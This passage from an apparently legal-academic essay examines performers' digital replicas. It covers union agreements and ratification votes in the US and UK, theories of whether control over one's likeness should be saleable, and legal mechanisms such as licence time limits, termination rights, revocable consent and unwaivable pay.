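If all hundred refuse together, the producer has nobody to hire, and its outside option falls from $4,800 to nothing. The formula then gives a fee of $2,600. Adding the rider, which is worth $300 to the producer and costs the actor $800, would raise the fee by $550 to $3,150 and leave each of them $250 worse off. The union puts the day player in the same bargaining position as the star, so the actor and the producer leave the rider out, as the star and the studio did.

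The same arithmetic may explain why the union did not hold out for a ban on replicas. If a replica saves a producer $1,000 on a stunt and costs the actor little, both can gain by splitting the savings. It is in the union's interest to allow that use for a fee and exclude uses that cost performers more than they bring in.

Real strikes are less decisive than the one in the example. During a strike, studios can release finished films and shoot with performers the union does not represent, while the actors lose pay. After 118 days both sides had reasons to settle, and the side under more pressure gives way on more points. This is one plausible reason the settlement lacks a rule on refusal and the ban on AI training that many members wanted.

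A union can also consider the harm that one performer's signature does to other performers. Each of the ten performers in the earlier example had reason to ignore that harm when signing alone. But a union has no similar reason to consider people outside its membership. For example, a rule that protects union background actors up to a minimum number does nothing for the non-union extras whom the production would have hired beyond that number.

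The gains would not last if studios could ask each actor to sign them away. In *J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB* (1944), the US Supreme Court held that employers may not use individual contracts to reduce what a collective agreement gives workers. The California court reasoned the same way in de Havilland's case that year. A star may negotiate better terms than the minimum, but a day player cannot accept worse ones. Labour law therefore prevents her from waiving the protections that the union bargained for.

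### Whether a majority can consent for everyone

An agreement that members vote to accept also binds those who voted against it. Under American labour law, a union with majority support represents everyone in the group it bargains for, including people who never joined, and must represent them all fairly. If consent to a replica has to be personal, it may seem odd that other people's votes could supply it.

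For most replicas, each actor still gives or refuses her own consent, however she voted on the 2023 agreement. The agreement sets the conditions under which a producer may ask for her consent. But the union or the producer decides some other questions without her.

| Decision under the 2026 film agreement | Who can refuse |
|---|---|
| Scanning a performer, or using her replica in another film | The performer, though refusing a scan may cost her the part |
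| Using a dead performer's replica when nobody can find her representative | The union |
| Selling a replica to another company | Nobody, but the seller stays responsible unless the union approves the buyer |
| Using a synthetic performer in a human role | The union can bargain and go to arbitration |
| Licensing performances to train a public AI system | Nobody, though the union can ask for a meeting |
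| Altering a performance within the script she received | Nobody |

In the last two rows, an individual performer has no say, and a majority accepted that on her behalf. Rothman's objection to statutes that accept union representation in place of a specific description is strongest for these rows. It is much weaker for the first row, where the union has added to what an individual could demand.

The votes give only modest evidence of members' consent. In 2023, 78.33 per cent of voters approved the deal on a turnout of just over 38 per cent, so about 30 per cent of eligible members voted for it and 8 per cent against. In 2026, 91.42 per cent approved on a turnout of 19.25 per cent, so fewer than 18 per cent of eligible members voted for the deal and fewer than 2 per cent against. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* questioned how strong a mandate the 2026 vote gave. Low turnout is a reason for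 caution, but members who strongly objected had three weeks to vote. The drop in no votes suggests that opposition had faded, though many members may simply have expected the deal to pass.

Turnout also does not show whether the members most affected by the terms voted. Fortune (2023) reported that all 145,000 members could vote on the 2023 deal, although only about 60,000 worked under the film and television contract. A radio host with no prospect of being scanned had the same vote as a background actor. Series regulars with good agents also voted on terms that matter most to performers without good agents.

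Members also had to accept or reject each agreement as a whole. The 2026 package included annual pay rises of 3 per cent and the merger of two pension plans, which some members had wanted for more than a decade. A member who disliked the training clause could reject it only by voting against the pay rises and the pension merger as well. A contract of adhesion gives an individual actor the same kind of choice, but the union had first bargained over the package on members' behalf, whereas nobody bargains for an actor who receives a standard form.

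Another problem is that members normally vote on the union's summary, because drafting the full contract takes weeks. In 2023 some asked to see the wording, and Crabtree-Ireland released a full draft during the voting period. If an actor should read a replica clause before signing it, members should also be able to read the clause before voting on it.

The case for binding dissenters to a union agreement rests less on their consent than on fair representation. Without a binding agreement, an actor who held out for better terms would lose parts to those who accepted worse, so she too needs everyone to be bound. This argument justifies minimum terms that everyone must observe. It is a much weaker justification for giving away a permission that a member would have withheld, such as permission for AI training, because refusing it would not undercut anyone's pay.

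A majority vote also binds members for a period in which the technology may change a great deal. The 2026 agreement runs until 30 June 2030, and its drawback, according to RedShark News, is that the union has no right to strike over AI until then. The union can still take breaches to arbitration, but it must accept anything the negotiators failed to foresee.

### Performers outside the agreements

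Non-union voice actors have none of these protections, and they face a legal obstacle to refusing terms together. American antitrust law exempts employees who bargain through a union, but freelancers who run their own businesses risk breaking it if they agree with one another on the terms they will accept. An association can publish model clauses and advise members to insist on them, but cannot call a strike.

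The agreements mostly don't cover reality television either. Union contracts cover many hosts and professional performers on unscripted programmes, but contestants and ordinary participants generally appear under the producer's own release, such as the perpetual one that Rothman examined for *America's Got Talent*. New formats can also lack full coverage. The Association of Talent Agents reports that vertical micro-dramas, very short serials made for phones, do not get all the normal contract terms when an AMPTP company makes them. If the union and producers later fail to agree on terms, the union may publish recommendations for performers to use when they negotiate individually.

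The United Kingdom has no general right in a person's image, so British performers have fewer rights to withhold and rely more on contracts for protection. Equity had last negotiated its film and television terms with Pact, the producers' trade body, in 2021. By late 2025 the two were in a stalemate, with AI a main cause, according to C21Media's *UK performers prepared to take industrial action over AI in landslide vote*.

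In Equity's ballot that December, almost everyone who voted was willing to refuse scans on set. Refusing scans would cost performers less than a strike, because they would keep working and being paid. But they could not yet act on the vote, because industrial action in Britain needs a separate statutory ballot, as IBC explained.

The vote is also better evidence of what the affected performers wanted than either American ratification. Equity polled only people who had worked under the agreement, and most of them answered. It asked about AI separately from pay and pensions. But voting yes was easy because it committed nobody to anything.

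Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries* quotes Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, calling the 2026 American terms "a clear global minimum standard" for scanning, consent, data security and pay, and saying that British terms should build on them. In June 2026 Equity members approved an agreement for programmes commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. It requires producers to get informed consent before they recreate or reuse a performance digitally.

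Pact and Equity reached their own deal in November 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that producers would have to pay performers for using their replicas and get their permission for each project. Producers would also have to limit access to people with a legitimate business need, and could not use a replica during a strike if it required the performer's consent. The last two terms closely match the American ones, which suggests that the American precedent shaped the deal. The threat to refuse scans may also have helped get Pact to accept it, but the evidence does not separate their effects.

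Equity told members that the offer has no explicit protection against using their performances to train AI, though the union had asked for informed consent. The American union had also failed to win that. Almost 8,000 members could vote until 30 November. According to *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026), this was the first time that all featured artists and stunt performers could vote on such terms. Equity recommended accepting the offer, which includes a 24 per cent rise in minimum pay for the biggest films, so its members, too, had to decide on pay and replicas in a single vote.

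Agents and actors who objected to AI clauses for child voice actors turned to publicity instead. *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* (Knapp, 2026) reported that more than 900 people had signed their open letter. Such a letter can embarrass a studio that depends on parents' goodwill, but it doesn't prevent the studio from offering the same clauses to other children.

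## Whether control over one's voice and likeness should be saleable

Statutes and union agreements improve the terms on which an actor signs a replica clause, but they leave open whether there are terms no actor should be able to agree to, even with a good lawyer and a large fee. American law already bans people from selling their votes or kidneys on any terms, though they may donate a kidney.

### Degrees of alienability

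Lawyers call a right alienable if its holder can transfer it, and alienability comes in degrees. In 1972 two American legal scholars, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, described three ways for the law to protect an entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must pay a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take it without permission and pay a sum set by a court or other official body. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not transfer it even to a willing buyer. All three rules can apply to the same thing, such as a house. The owner may sell it at her own price, the government may take it for a road and compensate her, and a court may refuse to uphold a sale she made while too drunk to understand it.

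In 1985, Susan Rose-Ackerman counted any restriction on owning, using or transferring a thing as a form of inalienability. Under that definition, inalienability is a matter of degree. An outright assignment of the right of publicity is the least restricted transfer, the example rider is nearly as unrestricted, and a licence for one film is far more restricted. Lee Anne Fennell added in 2009 that such restrictions can change what people try to acquire. A studio that could not resell a replica or keep it for unplanned projects would have less reason to ask for "any project".

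The law could limit such sales on the ground that the actor was in a weak bargaining position, with no lawyer, no time or no other work. It could also limit them on the ground that control over one's own face and voice is too closely tied to personhood for anyone to give up. Rothman separates the two grounds. She accepts that the most powerful film stars can protect themselves by contract, but asks whether a broad release should be permissible even when the person signing it had a lawyer and gave informed consent.

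She also set aside arguments from economic inequality, because the people with the most valuable publicity rights are the least likely to be pressed into selling them. That was reasonable in 2012, when the value of these rights came mostly from fame, but it is less reasonable now that a scan of an unknown extra is valuable to a studio that can use it instead of hiring her.

### Rothman's argument against transfer

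Rothman's argument begins with the conflict between the person depicted (the identity-holder) and whoever owns the right of publicity (the publicity-holder). She imagines that the actor James Franco wants to praise a brand of yogurt for free. A company that owned his right of publicity could stop him in the hope of selling his endorsement to a competitor, or could let an oil company he objects to use his name. Its ownership could also put him out of work, because film studios need permission to use an actor's likeness and many would hire someone else rather than negotiate with a third party.

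She then argues that nobody can separate an identity from the person who has it. A federal appeals court made a similar point in 1935, when it held that "Fame is not merchandise." The golfer Tiger Woods earned an estimated $40 million to $60 million a year from endorsements before scandals drove many sponsors away. If a company had owned his right of publicity, he could have destroyed much of its value and the company could have damaged his career, each without the other's consent. Even after a transfer, a person can sue for defamation or for a false claim that she endorses a product, so the buyer never gets complete control.

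She concludes from this that a full transfer is impossible as well as undesirable, which goes too far. Her own examples show companies with real power over people, and if a transfer gave them no power, there would be little need to forbid it. Labour is also inseparable from the worker, yet people sell it every day. Inseparability does establish that the person depicted has to live with someone else's decisions. A replica makes this worse because it can perform without the actor. A studio can therefore detach it from the actor more completely than it could the actor's labour, but viewers still attribute the performance to the actor.

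Rothman then considers whether transfer serves the reasons for having a right of publicity. If the right protects a person's autonomy, selling it defeats the purpose. If it rewards the work of building a reputation, licensing can do that without a transfer, as it already did for the baseball players in *Haelan*. If it prevents unjust enrichment, transfer can cause more of it, because a buyer may acquire a young performer's right before anyone knows its value. That value is hard to know. One jury awarded a model $330,000 in damages and more than $15 million in profits after Nestlé used his picture without permission, when the fee for using it would have been $2,000. An appeal court later reversed the judgment.

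The appeal to autonomy is the most contestable step, because selling is also a choice. *Whose Who?* (Haemmerli, 1999) bases the right of publicity on Kant's philosophy of freedom and still treats it as property. In its example, the comedian Eddie Murphy may object to a truthful car advertisement because he wants a fee, dislikes the advertisement or does not wish to appear, and the decision should be his whatever the reason. A defender of free sale could add that he should also be able to let someone else make that decision.

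Rothman answers with John Stuart Mill's argument about slavery. Mill thought that people should generally be free to dispose of their own lives, but not to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified it. The comparison is weak for most licences, and Rothman grants that physical enslavement is a far greater harm. Someone who has sold her likeness can still move house, marry and change jobs. But Mill's reasoning can apply with more force as a contract takes away more of a person's later choices. It is a strong objection to a contract for "any project, in any medium, in perpetuity", but a weak one to a ten-year licence for one animated character.

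### O. J. Simpson's creditors

If the right of publicity were ordinary property, creditors could take it. In *Motion for Transfer and Assignment of Right of Publicity*, Polak (2006) asked a California court to give O.J. Simpson's right to Fred Goldman, Ronald Goldman's father, to collect the unpaid judgment against Simpson. According to Fox News' *O.J. Simpson Retains Rights to His Image*, Judge Linda Lefkowitz refused because a forced transfer would harm a living celebrity's privacy. In a passage quoted in IBJ's *Still chasing O.J*, she condemned Simpson's "ghoulish" appearance at a slasher film convention but thought that a transfer raised due process questions.

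Goldman's lawyer, Jonathan Polak, said the family mainly wanted the money Simpson made from appearances and autographs, but the transfer would have given them much more. Simpson's lawyer told Fox News that the Goldmans could have spoken on Simpson's behalf. Rothman thinks they could have sold shirts showing his face with the words "I Did It", used a digital replica of him to endorse products, and perhaps stopped Simpson himself from promoting his book.

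Some bankruptcy scholars find the result hard to justify. Credit Slips' *OJ, Rights of Publicity, and Debtor-Creditor Relationships* (2006) argued that if state law treats the right as property, a creditor with a court judgment should be able to reach it. After all, some athletes already put their publicity rights into companies that manage them. A law review comment, *What's in a Name*, defends the ruling under existing law but would let unpaid creditors obtain transfers of publicity rights in future. Melissa Jacoby and Diane Zimmerman, two law professors, had earlier objected that celebrities should not get the benefits of property without its burdens.

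Rothman agrees that this is unfair on some level, but would fix it by limiting voluntary sales as well. That limit does not follow from the Simpson ruling alone. As she acknowledges, some states protect a family home from creditors while leaving the owner free to sell it. The ruling is therefore good authority against taking control of a person's identity by force, but only indirect support for stopping that person from selling it.

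The ruling also left creditors free to pursue Simpson's earnings, which Rothman approves of. Income and control can therefore go to different people, although income is harder to collect without control. About two decades after the civil verdict, the Associated Press reported that another judge would not order Simpson to hand over his autograph money until Goldman's lawyer identified who had paid him. A company that bought a share of an actor's future licensing income, but left every decision to her, would have similar trouble collecting and would presumably pay less for the share.

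### What a market does to the seller

Margaret Jane Radin, an American property scholar, developed the best-known theory of why some things should not be bought and sold. She distinguished things that money can replace from things bound up with who a person is. Money can compensate a jeweller who loses a wedding ring from stock, but not a widow who loses her own. *Market-Inalienability* (1987) argues that selling personal things can teach people to regard themselves and others as interchangeable goods. Radin thought people should be free to give some of these things away but not to sell them.

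A rule that allowed gifts but banned sales would suit performers badly. Actors have always sold their faces and voices, and few think less of themselves for it. The rule would also let an actor give a studio perpetual control for nothing but forbid her to charge for a single scene, which is nearly the opposite of what she needs. The personhood objection to the rider is that she loses control, whether or not she is paid. Radin also saw that bans can hurt the people they are meant to protect. A poor person who may not sell something personal loses the income and remains poor, a problem Radin called the double bind.

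In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), the philosopher Debra Satz looks at the relationship between buyer and seller. She gives four signs that a market is harmful: weak agency among some participants, special vulnerability among some participants, extreme harm to individuals, and extreme harm to society. Agency is weak when people know little about what they are trading, or when someone else trades on their behalf, as Brooke Shields's mother did. Satz does not think every such market should be closed, since better information or a stronger bargaining position may fix the problem.

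The argument therefore applies to some stars, although it seems to concern only the poor. A lawyer can explain every word of a perpetual licence to a rich client, but cannot tell her what a studio will be able to do with her replica in thirty years. Her wealth means she does not have to sign, and a large fee may compensate her for the uncertainty, but she still cannot know what she is selling.

### A performance that the performer cannot refuse

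Mundy-Jackson compares a replica to a court order to perform, relying on the rule under which a judge could bar Johanna Wagner from singing at a rival theatre but could not make her sing. He argues that if the holder of a performer's publicity rights may generate the performance instead, the holder can use technology to get round the rule.

Some of the usual reasons for the rule do not apply to replicas, since a studio using one has no unwilling performer to supervise and forces nobody to work. Mundy-Jackson therefore relies on another reason, that a court order would force an act of self-expression. He adds that the difference between the actor and her replica does not matter to an audience that cannot tell them apart, and matters little to an actor whom everyone believes gave the performance.

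His argument becomes stronger if we consider what the old rule let a performer do. An actor under contract could always walk out and bear the consequences, and the scene she objected to would not be made with her in it. A perpetual replica licence removes that option because the replica can be used without her doing anything. This supports giving her some way to stop a use, perhaps at a price, but it does not show that she should be unable to license a replica at all.

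Mundy-Jackson also compares likenesses with body parts. Federal law has banned the sale of organs for transplant since 1984 but permits the sale of blood plasma, so the law does not treat every sale of something bodily as degrading. A likeness resembles plasma in that licensing it once does not use it up. But the buyer of a likeness, unlike the buyer of a kidney or plasma, can make the seller appear to say things.

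He urges courts to be as cautious as the Supreme Court of California was in *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990). In that case, a doctor had developed a profitable cell line from a patient's cells without telling him. The court refused to let the patient sue as the owner of the cells, partly because it thought the legislature should decide such matters, and the researchers kept them. Similar caution would protect a performer if replica licences were unenforceable until the legislature acted, but would leave her exposed if they were valid in the meantime.

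### The case for letting people sell

Richard Epstein, a legal scholar who favours free markets, starts from the view that a sale moves property to someone who values it more and benefits both sides, since otherwise they would not trade. On this view, restricting sales needs a special justification, mainly harm to people outside the deal. Georgia's highest court went further about publicity rights in 1982, holding that celebrities could hardly exploit their names and likenesses fully unless they could assign them.

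Long commitments can pay. Mundy-Jackson notes that LeBron James has a lifetime contract with Nike worth about $1 billion, roughly twice his career earnings from playing in the NBA. But he doubts that free assignment is essential. After the NCAA stopped preventing college athletes from selling endorsements, a market emerged that was worth up to $1 billion by 2023. This evidence is limited, because the NCAA had closed the market through its power over who could play, and a ban on assignments would not have removed that power. Still, it shows that people can earn a great deal from their identities without first transferring the right to a company.

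Epstein's exception for harm to outsiders also matters more for replicas than for most property. In the earlier example of ten performers, each one who signed reduced the work available to the other nine. An economist with no interest in personhood could support limiting sales for that reason, though a tax or a minimum fee might address the harm as well as a ban would.

Limiting what adults may sign can also be criticized as paternalistic, because the state seems to claim that it knows a performer's interests better than she does. Calabresi and Melamed accepted that some inalienability rules are paternalistic, but they thought people would choose other such rules to restrain their later selves, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast.

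Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and legal scholar, offered a different reply to the charge of paternalism in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000). She argued that a court may decline to enforce a harsh contract because it is unwilling to help one person exploit another, not because it has judged what is good for the weaker party. People are entitled to refuse their help for reasons of their own. A refusal on these grounds does not imply that the actor is unable to judge her own interests, and it does not override her present wishes, since she is the one asking the court to disregard the rider.

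The reply applies less well to replicas, because a studio that already has a scan can use it without a judge's help, whereas Ora Lee Williams's furniture store needed a court to enforce its contract. A judge who disregards the rider is actively helping the actor to stop a film. Shiffrin's defenders could answer that the studio does need the law's help, because without a valid licence it would be infringing the actor's right. But her argument depends on finding exploitation, so it cannot justify a limit on a star who struck a good bargain. It also does not remove the cost to people who want to sell, since a buyer who expects courts to release the seller will offer her less.

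Film companies also worry that likeness laws could restrict speech. In the 2026 symposium issue of the Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts, Benjamin Sheffner, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, describes the spread of these laws from merchandise to films as potentially worrisome. He told a US Senate subcommittee in 2024 that *Forrest Gump* showed its hero talking with dead presidents, and that requiring consent would let the presidents' heirs, or companies that acquired the heirs' rights, censor portrayals they disliked.

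He is concerned about how far the right reaches, and that concern partly supports limits on transfer. If nobody could sell the right to a company, film-makers would face fewer corporate owners with a financial interest in blocking a portrayal. Studios would lose more as licensees, because a studio that has paid for a film needs to know that no performer can withdraw from it years later. Rothman's proposal would protect studios against this. An actor could not object to the continued distribution of a film she agreed to appear in, but could object if the studio reanimated her for a sequel.

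### Performers who want to license

James Earl Jones, the voice of Darth Vader in the *Star Wars* films, was in his nineties when he agreed to let the Ukrainian company Respeecher recreate his younger voice from old recordings. The television series *Obi-Wan Kenobi* used the recreated voice in 2022. He was rich and famous, and nobody had made a job depend on his agreement, so the weakness argument gives no reason to interfere. The personhood argument gives little more reason, at least for that series, because he was allowing his voice to be used for one character that he had played for decades.

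In 2025, after James Earl Jones's death, the video game *Fortnite* let players hold unscripted conversations with Darth Vader in his voice. Some players quickly got the character to swear, and the game's maker changed it. Jones's family supported the project. A narrow licence for a character thus became less predictable once software wrote the lines. Rothman thinks identity does become separable from the person at death, and would let relatives control it for a limited time because they have their own interest in how others portray someone they loved.

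Treatment for throat cancer badly damaged the actor Val Kilmer's voice, and in 2021 the company Sonantic built a synthetic one from his old recordings for him to use. A ban on voice replicas would have denied him that voice, but a ban on selling control over one's voice would not have harmed him, because he was using the replica himself. His case does show that control can shift without any sale of the right. Spotify bought Sonantic the following year, and Makena Binker Cosen argues in the Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts that control over a consumer's replica tends to move gradually to whichever platform hosts it.

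Any limit on such sales is hardest to justify for an actor who is retiring and has a family to support. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a studio offers her $2 million for a perpetual licence to use her replica in any role. If the law let her sell only five years at a time, the studio might pay $600,000. She could license the replica again later, and her heirs might be able to after her death. But she, rather than the studio, would bear the risk that nobody will want to use her replica in five years. If she needs the money now to care for a disabled child, the chance of earning more later is a poor substitute for the larger payment.

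Rothman accepts the loss and thinks it appropriate to forgo some money, as the law does when it forbids people to sell themselves into slavery. That answer does not adequately address this actor, who understands the sale and has a good reason for it. A better argument for restricting the sale is that she may come to regret it. The studio could resell the licence, and Mundy-Jackson points out that a celebrity who trusted the original buyer may object to the next one. The actor is selling mainly for the money, and her main regret would be losing the power to refuse a particular use. A licence that ran for many years but let her refuse degrading roles might be worth, say, $1.5 million to the studio. The limit would then cost her $500,000, which is a real sacrifice for a protection she did not ask for.

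### What follows from each reason

If the objection to the rider is that the seller had little bargaining power, the law should not protect sellers who had real power to refuse. Suppose a day player and a star both signed the perpetual clause at thirty, the day player for a day's scale and the star for $20 million, and at sixty both are appalled to see themselves in the same advertisement. Only the day player could escape the clause. That is defensible, since the star was paid to take the risk. It also means that the law must decide who had real power, and the test in the replica statutes, whether the performer had a lawyer, is a poor measure of it.

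If the objection to selling control over one's voice and likeness is based on personhood, the limit also applies to stars and retiring actors. It must therefore be narrow enough to justify overriding people who know what they want. It would bar the sale of open-ended control over what someone appears to say and do, but would not regulate fees or prevent the sale of rights to licensing income. Unfair prices would therefore remain possible. A client could pay a voice actor nothing extra for a modest two-year licence, and ask for another with every job.

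The personhood argument also helps least where nobody can recognise the performer, as with an extra in a crowd scene or a narrator whose recordings train a general speech model. Both may still lose work. Their complaint is about pay and bargaining power, so a right that no one could sign away would do little for them unless it came with a rule about payment.

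## Forms a limit on transfer can take

A rule that requires a performer's consent does not limit what she can consent to. In 2025 the Danish government proposed amending its copyright act to ban publishing realistic digital imitations of a person's face or voice without that person's permission. The protection would last until fifty years after the person's death, with exceptions for satire and parody. A law like this gives performers a right to refuse, which British performers largely lack, but an actor who signs the example rider has given the permission it requires. To protect her after she signs, the law must restrict what she can hand over or guarantee her something in return.

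### Licences without assignment

Nebraska's privacy statute does not let people assign the right to control commercial uses of their identity. A company can still defend a use by showing that the person agreed to it, so long as the use did not go materially beyond the agreement. The US Copyright Office's 2024 recommendation for a federal replica law also allowed licences but not assignments, with extra safeguards for children.

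A ban on assignment would prevent the situation in Rothman's example, where a company owns James Franco's right of publicity and stops him from praising a yogurt. Performers would lose little, mainly the chance to sell the right to an investor or borrow against it. A star who wants a company to manage her endorsements could still grant it a license.

A ban on assignment does not affect the rider, which is already a licence. Lawyers could replace any assignment with an exclusive, perpetual licence for every purpose, so the ban achieves little unless the law also limits licences.

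### A time limit

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would create a federal right to authorise replicas of one's voice or likeness, would bar people from assigning that right while alive. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee approved would also rule out involuntary transfers through bankruptcy, liens or court orders, so creditors like Simpson's could not take the right.

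A licence from a living adult would be valid "only to the extent" that it lasts no longer than ten years, so a judge would probably shorten a perpetual licence rather than cancel it. The licence would also have to be in writing and carry the performer's own signature. It would be valid "only if" it included a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, so a licence for "any project" would probably be invalid altogether. A studio could therefore keep "in perpetuity" in its forms without legal penalty, and some performers would believe they were bound forever.

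The bill is stricter than California's statute in that having a lawyer does not excuse a vague description, so stars get the same protection as day players. A child's licence would need a court's approval, could last at most five years and would end at eighteen. The releases that Brooke Shields's mother signed had none of these limits.

After a licence expires, the company may go on using finished work on the licence's terms. A studio could keep selling, with no time limit, a film that contains the replica, but could not put the replica in a new one. This exception is hard to avoid, since few investors would finance a film that became unlawful to show after ten years. In a text-to-speech service, clips customers had already made could stay in use, but the company would need a new licence to offer more.

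A time limit is easy to apply because, as with California's seven-year rule for personal services, a judge only has to check the dates. It helps performers whose replicas are still valuable when the licence ends. It does less for performers in crowd scenes, partly because the bill covers only a "readily identifiable" likeness and excludes "fleeting or negligible" uses. It also would not affect older contracts, since a licence holder would be liable only if the licence was signed after the bill became law.

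Rothman objects to this approach because a time-limited licence can still give someone else broad control of a person's identity. A ten-year licence can be exclusive and list dozens of uses. The bill also has no rule on renewals, so a client could ask a voice actor for a new ten-year licence with every job. The bill counts a company as a "right holder" if a licence gives it the power to authorise uses. The committee's version requires a living person's own signature on a licence, which might stop such a company from passing its permission on freely, but a court would have to decide whether this requirement covers a deal between two companies.

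The objection is a strong argument that the bill is not a complete answer, but a weaker argument against the time limit itself. Ten years of broad control is much less than a lifetime of it, and the performer can bargain again when the ten years end.

A licence needs neither the time limit nor the description if it is governed by a union agreement that "addresses digital replicas", presumably because a union can judge what its members need. SAG-AFTRA members would lose little, given the consent rules in their film agreement. But the exception applies whatever terms the agreement sets for replicas, so a weak union could accept perpetual licences. SAG-AFTRA supports the bill, and its members addressed an open letter to Congress (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*).

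Congress had not passed the NO FAKES Act by late November 2026. The bill is the fourth version in about three years, according to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Manatt. A Senate committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), a press release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Senator Ted Cruz then blocked it on his own on 30 September. On 21 November, the head of a leading talent agency was still pressing for the bill amid a debate over free speech, according to Galindo's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors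 will have to reintroduce it.

### A right to end the deal later

Another approach lets a performer sign a long licence but gives her the power to end it. Section 203 of the US Copyright Act gives authors this power. An author who transferred or licensed a copyright in 1978 or later can generally end the grant during a five-year period that begins 35 years after signing. She must give between two and ten years' notice. If she has died, her family can end the grant.

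Congress adopted the rule in 1976 because authors often bargain from a weak position. This is partly because nobody can know what a work is worth until someone has exploited it. An unknown actor licensing a scan is also in a weak position, and nobody can know what the scan is worth until someone has used it.

Authors cannot waive this right to terminate in advance. Under the previous statute, copyright lasted 28 years and the author could then renew it, which was supposed to give her a second chance to sell. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that she could sell the renewal before it fell due, so publishers could ask for both terms in the original contract. Congress therefore made Section 203 apply despite "any agreement to the contrary". The California court had used the same reasoning when it refused to let de Havilland sign away the seven-year limit.

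Lawmakers would need to change two features of Section 203 of the Copyright Act to apply it to replicas. It excludes works that employees create in their jobs, and film actors are usually employees, so copying the exclusion would leave out the people with the least power. The 35-year wait before an author can end a grant is also too long, since an actor scanned at thirty could not stop the studio until she was sixty-five. Section 203 lets existing adaptations stay in circulation after the author ends the grant but bars the buyer from making new ones, and that feature is worth keeping.

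The length of the period largely determines what the protection costs performers in fees. Suppose a replica will earn the same amount every year forever, and a buyer treats money due next year as worth 7 per cent less than it would be worth today with interest. The share of the licence's present value that comes after year T is then:

> 1 / (1.07)^T

That share is 9 per cent after 35 years, 51 per cent after ten and 71 per cent after five. The retiring actor in the earlier example, who could sell a perpetual licence for $2 million, would get about $1.81 million if she could end it after 35 years, $983,000 if it lasted ten, and $574,000 if it lasted five. Real replicas will not earn a steady income. A studio may also expect an actor's face to lose its appeal long before year 35, in which case a late right to terminate would reduce the price even less.

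A licence with a time limit ends even if the performer does nothing, whereas one she can terminate continues until she gives notice. A star's lawyer will remember when notice can be given, but a background actor may not recall signing the voucher, let alone know who now owns her scan.

### Consent that can be withdrawn

If a studio relies on a performer's consent to process her data, European Union data protection law lets her withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. She can then ask the studio to erase the data, unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. She cannot sign away the right to withdraw, but that right does not apply if the studio has a legal basis other than consent.

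A right to withdraw consent protects an actor who, at fifty, is appalled by terms she accepted at twenty-five. It also exposes the studio to the hold-up problem more than any other limit does, because an actor could threaten to withdraw in the last week of editing. A workable version would have to exempt films already in production or make the actor pay the studio's wasted costs, which few day players could afford.

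Even where the right is clear, a company may not be able to undo what it has done with the data. *Illusions of Control* (Binker Cosen, 2026) examines consumer platforms, where people clone themselves. Deletion there typically means disabling the replica attached to one account and sometimes also removing the recordings behind it. A company may reuse the data it keeps or expose it in a security breach. A customer who suspects this needs access to the platform's internal systems to prove it, which she can usually get only after a judge lets her lawsuit proceed. Lehrman and Sage's claim over training ran into a similar obstacle. Binker Cosen concludes that revocable consent is closer to a promise than a technical guarantee.

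A body scan made for a film is a set of files, and a studio that has kept track of its copies can delete them. The 2026 union rule limiting access to replicas makes that easier. A voice client that has mixed an actor's recordings with thousands of others in a general speech model may be unable to remove the actor's influence without retraining the model. Withdrawing consent is therefore more useful for a scan than for a trained voice model. An actor who doesn't want her voice in such a model would do better to refuse before the recording session.

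### Approval of each use

A law could instead let the performer license a replica but require her approval before each new use. The union film agreement already does roughly this by requiring approval for each project, and Keanu Reeves's clause requires his approval for individual changes to his performance. A statute could extend this protection to people without a union or leverage.

This limit fits the personhood argument better than a time limit does, because a performer may object to a degrading role in the second year as much as in the twelfth. It also lets her bargain over each use when its value is clearer. But as with specific consent, a producer can make her next job depend on her agreeing, so the rule protects her choice only once she no longer needs work from that producer.

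Whether a rule requiring performers' approval is practical depends on how much each approval covers. Requiring approval of every line would make a text-to-speech service impossible, since customers write the text and expect to hear it at once. Approval by project suits films. For a voice service, a performer could approve some kinds of use, such as reading books aloud, and exclude others, such as political messages.

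Approval also takes time and money. Suppose a studio wants to fill a stadium scene with scans of three hundred background actors from an earlier film, and finding each actor and getting a signature costs $50. The studio would spend $15,000 before paying any of the actors. It might generate an anonymous crowd instead, which would protect the actors' likenesses but earn them nothing. A union or collecting society that held current addresses and could pass on requests would reduce the cost.

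### Pay that cannot be signed away

The limits described so far protect control, but a background actor may care more about being paid for the second film than about appearing in it. A European directive on rental and lending protects performers' income even after they transfer their rights. A performer who transfers her rental right in a film or recording keeps a claim to fair payment when someone rents it out, and she cannot waive that claim. Collecting societies can gather the money for her, so she does not have to pursue each user.

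The 2019 copyright directive entitles performers who license or transfer their rights for exploitation to "appropriate and proportionate" pay. They are also generally entitled to a report, at least once a year, on how their work is used and what it earns. If the original fee turns out to be disproportionately low compared with later revenue, they can claim more. Contracts may not exclude the reporting and adjustment rules, although national law may limit reporting for performers whose contribution was not significant.

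These rules do not clearly cover replicas. They apply to rights in performances a person gave, while a replica shows one she did not give, and her claim over it may rest on her likeness or personal data instead. A film that uses both an actor's old footage and her replica would be especially hard to divide. But lawmakers could apply the same principles to replicas by statute, which would remove the rider's term that a day's wage is "full payment for these rights".

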